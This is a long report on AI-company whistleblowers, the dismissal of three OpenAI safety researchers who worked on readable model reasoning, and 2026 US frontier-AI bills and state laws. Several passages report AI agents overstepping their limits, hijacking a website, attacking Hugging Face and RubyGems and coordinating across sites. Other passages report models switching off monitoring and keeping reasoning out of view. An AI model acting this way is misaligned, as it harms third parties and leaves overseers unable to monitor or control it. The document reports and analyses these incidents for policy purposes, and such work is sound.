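Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September made headlines around the world. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In the statement reprinted in Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the AI race.

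On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. According to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, he said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its present path, which could end in human extinction. He argued that developers do not know how to stop AI systems from forming their own goals or acting on them. The council was considering a "kill switch" for rogue systems. Coxon thought it might help in the short term but preferred a slowdown.

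Coxon is well placed to judge how these companies train their models, but he relied on the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had already described in detail, and his reported testimony added no new facts about it. The hearing was more useful for bringing company representatives before elected officials. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned them of subpoenas. When Menin asked how likely a catastrophe was, Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know. According to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Dwyer added that a chance of 1, 10 or 20 percent would not be "remotely acceptable".

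Two other researchers left for METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building, and that his former manager, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. He also writes that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. His description of his colleagues is testimony about what staff believe, but it does not show that Anthropic hid those beliefs, since Hubinger had stated his estimate publicly.

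Benton's more practical complaint is that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to report near-misses as well as incidents, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let outsiders check whether they meet minimum safety standards.

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team at about the same time as Benton left Anthropic. He wrote that there was a "terrifying chance" of AI causing immense harm within five years, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He also said he had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. His warning was about the industry, and he did not accuse Google of any particular misconduct. At METR, he and Benton may be able to provide evidence rather than opinion, although METR's access still depends on the companies' consent.

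### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic in October, summarised in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework (its rules for managing severe risks) and overseen the safety reports on 12 frontier launches. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and that its approach to safety starts from confidence that staff can solve problems as they arise.

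thezvi quotes a more specific observation. As far as Robinson knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without meltdowns. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and to work with the layers of redundancy found at airports and nuclear plants. He also wanted new science that would show whether more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Unlike Coxon, he did not base his case mainly on human extinction.

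Robinson's claim about hiring is testimony, and OpenAI could refute it by naming the people he missed. In its reported reply, OpenAI instead described wider work with outside evaluators, better monitoring during training, and its willingness to pause training or hold back models. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and added that practices adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Agreement from a current employee makes Robinson's account more credible. But the account describes a weakness in OpenAI's culture and does not show that managers knew of a particular danger and hid it.

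### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other programs can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. The three helped write a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to check models' reasoning in this way, and they feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning where it could not be read.

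According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal in August for companies to agree not to pursue such designs. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Greenblatt also worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, had complained internally that METR might get too little access.

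On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day.

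OpenAI told the Journal that the three safety researchers it had fired had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the three had described. They said that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but did not explain the phrase.

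The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak says his managers cited the way he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and when she opened one sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, so the reason for Wang's dismissal is unclear.

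Critics quickly called this retaliation. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said in response to the first press report, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that three weak and different reasons, given at the same hour, were probably pretexts. The explanations do fit together badly, but an employer investigating a single leak could find different misconduct by different people and might keep the details private for legal reasons.

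OpenAI also had a legitimate secret to protect. Anthropic's October agreement with METR gives the evaluators "employee-like access" but excludes the design of Anthropic's models, because the company considers the risk of leaks too high. Korbak's answer about Signal is also reasonable, since people who work on security commonly use disappearing messages, but he can no longer use those messages to clear himself. Even Balesni was unsure of the motive. He said part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation, "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

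OpenAI had dismissed people in disputed circumstances before. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy. Press reports in February said she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations, because she feared it would harm users. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called false. The company also said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. The order of events is suspicious, but it does not show which account is true.

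### What SB 53 could do for the three researchers

SB 53 does not include outside safety organisations among the recipients to whom covered employees may report. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, but this did not make METR a public authority or its staff OpenAI employees. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak solely for what he told METR, the act would probably not help him, even if he had been describing a catastrophic danger. The older clause, which covers employees in all industries, also excludes reports to METR because METR is not a public body.

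The researchers' warnings inside the company could still be protected. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Korbak worked on the safety team, and Balesni and Wang on alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. Korbak is very likely a covered employee because of his part in the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni and Wang could plausibly be covered too, depending on their duties. Balesni took his proposal to an executive who might qualify as a superior, so that conversation could be a protected report.

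The content of the warning is a harder problem, because the act covers a lawful danger only when the danger arises from a catastrophic risk. A warning that future designs will make models harder to monitor concerns the loss of a safeguard, but a court might accept it if the researcher had tied it to a particular model and a particular way that model could escape control. Wang's stated worry that AI development "is moving too fast" would be too general on its own.

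Even if a court treated the warnings as protected, OpenAI could try to prove that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway. Proof that one of them gave model designs to an outsider would be a strong defence against that person's claim. Without such proof, OpenAI's changing explanations would count against it.

Outsiders can therefore conclude that the act leaves a gap for staff who work with independent evaluators, but not that OpenAI retaliated or that the researchers leaked anything. The gap is awkward because the companies are promising to bring in more evaluators. OpenAI's policy does not settle the matter, since it forbids punishing staff for raising concerns in good faith but treats unauthorised disclosure as misconduct. A lawsuit could force the company to produce its investigation file, but the researchers had not announced one by late November.

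SB 53 would not have protected Beiermeister's objections to erotic conversations, whatever OpenAI's real reason for dismissing her, because such conversations do not meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk.

### Sorting the disclosures

| Insider | Opinion about danger | Testimony about conduct | Company documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of Pacing the Frontier | Progress may outrun control | None | None |
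| Jacob Coxon | Loss of control more likely than not | General account of a race between companies | None |
| Joe Benton | Humanity may not survive the transition | Colleagues' fears about their own work | None |
| Josh Engels | High chance of immense harm within five years | None | None |
| David Robinson | OpenAI takes too little care | Pace of launches; lack of staff from older safety fields | None |
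| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Loss of readable reasoning is dangerous | Disputes over METR's access; their own dismissals | None |
| Ryan Beiermeister | A planned product would harm users | Denial of OpenAI's reason for dismissing her | None |

No document from these insiders has shown that a company knew of a danger it publicly denied, partly because these companies admit the general danger. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An internal memo with the same message would not embarrass them, whereas Addison Yeaman's memo about nicotine contradicted his company's public position.

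The companies have also published some of the specific facts themselves. Pachocki disputed The Information's report about Astra, but OpenAI then acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor. In October it disclosed that its models had switched off monitoring, close to what Korbak and his colleagues had feared. A company that discloses a risk and still sells the product may be reckless, but it has not concealed the risk.

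The evidence for concealment is stronger in the incidents that OpenAI did not disclose. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a 9 September letter asking OpenAI when it had learned that its agents were using other websites to coordinate. Outside researchers believed that OpenAI knew by June that agents had hijacked a German website, and that it had cut off their access. If so, OpenAI stayed silent for about three months. Rai (2026) reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that outside researchers said on 11 September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software package repository, in May.

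The public learned of both incidents from people outside OpenAI, and neither disclosure included the company's internal messages. California's investigators have not supplied the missing information. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 or more times the company lost control of its agents.

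A damning document would have to concern a specific test or product, such as staff messages from June urging managers to stop the tests, or an internal draft that contradicted one of the published safety reports. No such document has surfaced, and the dismissals make it less likely that an employee will supply one. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

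### Pressure without a regulator

Opinion and testimony may change a company's behaviour even if they never produce a law. Wiblin argues that staff who object or resign, journalists who investigate, and informed critics have achieved a lot with little effort. He says this is because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because executives fear that staff who come to see their employer as the villain will leave and be hard to replace. He adds that AI is moving too fast to wait for legislation.

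The events of September partly support him. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shook Coxon, who resigned days later. On 12 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation, Amodei proposed pacing frontier development and giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. By late October Anthropic had its agreement with METR, and OpenAI had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood. But the companies were also facing questions from senators and state attorneys general, so staff pressure was not the only cause.

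Wiblin's own example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. By his account, the bill would have let only the Commerce Secretary ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and would have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After the draft leaked and drew criticism, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Wiblin notes that the promised changes still gave states no power to halt training. The leak led to a partial concession, although it exposed Anthropic's lobbying rather than a hidden danger.

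A company can take back what it gave voluntarily. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) describes a series of events at OpenAI. On 12 September Altman called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea". On 29 September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to outside auditing. Two days later the company dismissed Korbak, its technical contact for METR. Koch, Turner and Scorah, who campaign for whistleblowers, conclude that under a voluntary system a company shares only what it wants.

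OpenAI has not withdrawn its promise. It says it is committed to embedding outside assessors, and the pilot went ahead. But METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The company therefore kept control over what evaluators could publish, and its staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. Without a law, an evaluator that a company shuts out has little recourse beyond its contract.

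When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses in 2024, it gave up a contractual right that it could not simply reclaim. A company can more easily drop a pilot, an internal policy or a promise to pace development. Critics who want lasting results without a regulator should therefore ask for commitments that someone outside the company can enforce.

OpenAI also stood by the dismissals despite criticism from members of Congress, campaigners and former staff, and did not publish its evidence. Staff have influence mainly because the companies need them. If Pacing the Frontier is right that AI may soon automate much of AI research, the companies will need them less, and threats to resign will have less effect just as the danger increases.

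## The bills and elections that followed in the United States

Staff can get AI companies to make promises, but only legislators can make those promises legally binding. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the frontier AI bills that its members introduced or revived after the attack on Hugging Face. Several states had frontier laws by then, but legislators had written nearly all of them before the attack, so the July exposures cannot have caused those.

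### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal bill closest to the demands of the right-to-warn letter is the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to the Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a lapse that could let a thief or a foreign power obtain AI technology. A violation is a breach of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a danger to public health, public safety or national security.

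The danger must be "substantial and specific", but Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not taken those words to require a catastrophe. The bill is wider than SB 53 in almost every respect:

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
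| Lawful dangers they may report | Substantial and specific dangers that the company has not properly addressed | Dangers from a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage |
| Recipients | Congress, the Justice Department, a superior | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, certain colleagues |
| Remedies | Reinstatement and double back pay | Court orders and legal fees; lawyers dispute whether damages are available |

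Under the federal bill, the engineer in the earlier example who expected a dosing fault to kill 40 patients would probably be protected if the company had ignored his warning. The outside tester would be in a better position, but her protection would not be certain, because she works for a contracting firm and a court would have to decide whether that makes her an independent contractor. An employee who testified to Congress would no longer have to wonder whether Congress is a "federal authority". Staff who took their concerns to an outside evaluator such as METR would gain no protection, so the bill would not settle the dispute over the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

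The bill also depends on other laws. A coalition of whistleblower groups supported it as a federal minimum in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), but warned that it "only fulfils its potential if we have meaningful AI laws". The warning applies to the protection for reports of lawbreaking, since there are few federal AI rules to break. The protection for reports of danger doesn't depend on other laws, and it matters more for frontier AI because creating the worst risks is mostly legal.

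The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* recorded no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say this version extended the protections to contractors, but The Legal 500 and Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describe the original bill as already covering them.

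In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The Legal 500 does not say who objected, or whether Grassley withdrew the request, and it lists the bill as still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, Grassley will have to introduce it again. The July attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation may have prompted the request, but the press did not report OpenAI's dismissals until 1 October, too late to have influenced it.

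### Three requests and three failures

Two other senators also sought unanimous consent that month. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, requested it to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a "kill switch" in every advanced model sold in the United States. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only delay action.

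On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz was also writing a bill on AI's "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). But on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

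In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. A year later they wrote to the leaders of Congress to ask for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their argument that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do. Congress went into recess without voting on the bill.

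Other legislators also gave the exposures as their reason for acting. Two House members, one from each party, cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026), a newspaper article by the Republican senator from Tennessee, opens with Coxon's warning, moves on to the July incidents, and then adds child abuse images, copyright, deepfakes and electricity bills to the case for legislation. This is good evidence that the exposures reached Congress and that legislators merged them with complaints they already had.

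The leaders who control the agenda resisted. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress should not "smother American innovation", and the House left for six weeks without acting. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Solender observes that Congress now passes large bipartisan laws mostly after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that followed the pandemic and the Capitol attack. The attack on a software company physically harmed no one and was evidently too small a crisis to prompt such a law.

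The short legislative calendar before an election may also explain some of the delay, but not all of it. Grassley's bill had been pending for 14 months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Hawley and Blumenthal's for more than nine.

### The FRONTIER Act and preemption

The most complete federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as SB 53. These developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits.

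WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce who would license the auditors. The Commerce Secretary could also stop work that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power would cover models a company uses only internally, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). California's emergency office has no such power. The Secretary still might not have been able to halt the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, because nobody outside OpenAI knew about them and the damage was far from catastrophic.

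Obernolte and Trahan had released most of the bill's content on 4 June in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, so the bill was not a response to the attack, even though it appeared two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) lists the draft's main terms as published safety frameworks, audits twice a year, reports of critical incidents and fines of up to $1 million a day.

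The draft also included preemption, the idea that has divided Congress most. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than the federal law does, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state rules. If Congress gave companies fifteen days to report an incident, a ceiling would cancel New York's 72-hour deadline and a floor would leave it in place.

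In its original form, the FRONTIER Act would bar states, under section 9(b), from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Section 9(b) would weaken protection for whistleblowers in California even if SB 53's whistleblower clauses survived. Those clauses work best for people who report breaches of the act's duties, and the ceiling would remove many of those duties. The state's general whistleblower law also covers breaches of federal law, so new federal duties would make up some of the loss.

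The technology industry argues that a single national rule would save money. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association's own economist assumed. The association also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but few of those concern frontier developers, so the count is a poor measure of the burden of the laws that section 9(b) would displace. The better argument for a national rule is that a model crosses state lines as soon as a company releases it, and that fifty sets of auditors would be wasteful. But that argument supports federal standards, which a federal minimum that states could exceed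 would also provide.

States have so far defeated attempts to stop them from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order that December told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some federal broadband funds for states with "onerous" rules. Governors and legislators of both parties objected (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze on state laws in Obernolte and Trahan's draft.

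On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed rather than a maximum. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

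Anthropic had backed down over state laws too, promising to rewrite the part of its leaked draft bill that resembled section 9(b). The two proposals differ more on emergencies. According to Rob Wiblin, Anthropic's draft left the decision to halt training to a court, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt directly.

The exposures of 2026 probably helped weaken the industry's position on preemption, since it is harder to argue against state incident rules after a string of incidents. But Trahan published her outline sixteen days after an election that gave her party the House and the Senate, and a majority does not need to concede as much to the other side.

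### The White House accord

The federal government's most visible response to the incidents was a voluntary accord, which companies can ignore without breaking the law. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House on 29 September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says that the accord left room for future regulation but relied mainly on voluntary steps, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

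The administration asked for a promise after the attack, but it had used stronger powers earlier. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use, and it lifted the controls at the end of the month. It also asked developers to submit new models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners. So the federal executive already had some legal power over the release of frontier models, and it had used that power because of national security concerns, without pressure from a scandal.

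One can defend the accord as a first step, because companies that have agreed to outside audits will find it harder to argue that mandatory audits are impossible. The accord's audits could also produce evidence for later laws. But its signatories can interpret their commitments as they like, and a president who calls the danger a hoax is unlikely to hold them to a strict interpretation.

### The states

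New York's RAISE Act is the state law on frontier AI most similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and after amendments earlier this year it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it has no whistleblower clauses, so employees must rely on New York's general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's.

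Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Its legislature normally finishes its main session at the end of May, so legislators very probably settled the text before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the attack. Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI law, SB 5, by early May, and the governor signed it over the objections of the trade association that wants a single national rule.

Utah's HB 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, as SB 53 does for covered employees. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who used to work in sales at Google, wrote the bill. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents to the state within 15 days and, if they ran popular chatbots, publish a plan to protect children.

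Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia's bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. The sequence strongly suggests that the letter contributed to the bill's failure, because Republicans control the Utah legislature and the bill had met no opposition in committee. The letter also seems inconsistent with the administration's promise to leave state child-safety rules alone, since the bill included one. Fiefia still beat a sitting Republican senator in June, with 69.5 percent of the primary vote.

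California is the only one of these states where a frontier measure became law after the attack. In early 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state recognise private bodies to assess AI models, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of conduct. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products.

| Measure | Main content | Timing | Could the July attack have caused it? |
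|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower clauses | Signed September 2025 | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025 | No |
| HB 286, Utah | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblowers' right to sue | Died in early 2026 | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier safety rules | Text very probably settled by the end of May 2026 | Very unlikely |
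| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Independent assessment; standards for auditors | Introduced in 2025; auditor law signed September 2026 | Not the idea, but perhaps the final vote and signature |

In California the attack may have removed some opposition. OpenAI, which had lobbied against state rules a year earlier, backed the auditor legislation in September. Newsom might have signed it anyway, since Anthropic supported it and it cost the companies little. It is the best American example so far of a frontier AI law that exposure helped to pass. Like the 1938 drug act, it was proposed before the event that helped it pass, though it is a much smaller law.

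### What voters were worried about

Many Americans were uneasy about AI before the incidents of 2026. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Two months later Reuters and Ipsos found that 71 percent were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently", and 61 percent were concerned about the electricity it needs.

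By September 2026 the incidents were well known. In a poll that month by AP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of respondents said that AI had been developing "too fast". AP also reports that Americans overwhelmingly want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. These results show that the public would accept regulation. They cannot show that the July attack changed anyone's mind, because pollsters had not asked the same question before it. People who answered "too fast" could just as easily have been worried about jobs, children's use of chatbots or power bills as about losing control of AI.

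The exit poll of 3 November has the same problem to a greater degree. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites a finding that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues attribute a similar result to NBC. The question combined AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it, so a voter angry about construction next door and a voter afraid of human extinction would have given the same answer. Voters can also call many issues a major factor, so the figure does not show how many would have put AI first.

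What voters and legislators did separates the concerns better than the polls do:

- **Data centres.** Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which asks state regulators to consider making companies pay for the power infrastructure their data centres need. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that it failed in the Senate on a vote of 57 to 43, three short of the 60 it needed, because most Democrats thought a voluntary measure too weak. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a different bill that includes protections for electricity customers.
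- **Jobs.** Legislators have proposed less here. Warner wants a fund for retraining workers, and he and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want a commission to study how to support them.
- **Loss of control.** Members have proposed kill switches, audits and even a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. The bills on advanced AI that reached the Senate floor in September did so only as requests for unanimous consent, and all of them failed.

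Data centres are easy to understand for most of the same reasons the elixir was in 1937. People can see the building, compare their electricity bills and name the company responsible. An escaped AI agent does not affect voters' lives in such visible ways. The politics of data centres may still help legislation on loss of control, because a candidate who campaigned against a local data centre may well vote for an audit of the company that owns it. But it could just as easily use up legislators' time and voters' anger, and a legislator who has lowered electricity bills can tell voters that he has dealt with AI.

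### The new majorities

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and gained six governorships for a total of 30. AI was one of many issues in the campaign, and perhaps not the largest. A separate AP-NORC poll published on 1 October found that only 17 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living, which is reason enough for a president's party to lose seats.

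The result still puts people with a record on frontier AI in a better position to legislate. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat on a platform that includes federal safety standards, fines for breaking them and protection for AI whistleblowers. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails.

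To pass these bills, Democrats will need four Republican votes in the Senate to reach 60, and two-thirds of both chambers if Trump vetoes them. They also disagree among themselves. AP reported on 4 December that legislators still had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain, on preemption, or on whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. Some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues.

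Congress can investigate without the president's agreement. From January, Democrats will chair committees that can issue subpoenas, and they have said they intend to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 and 2026 could only ask for answers, and OpenAI decided how much to tell them. A committee can demand the staff messages from May and June 2026 that OpenAI's reports left out.
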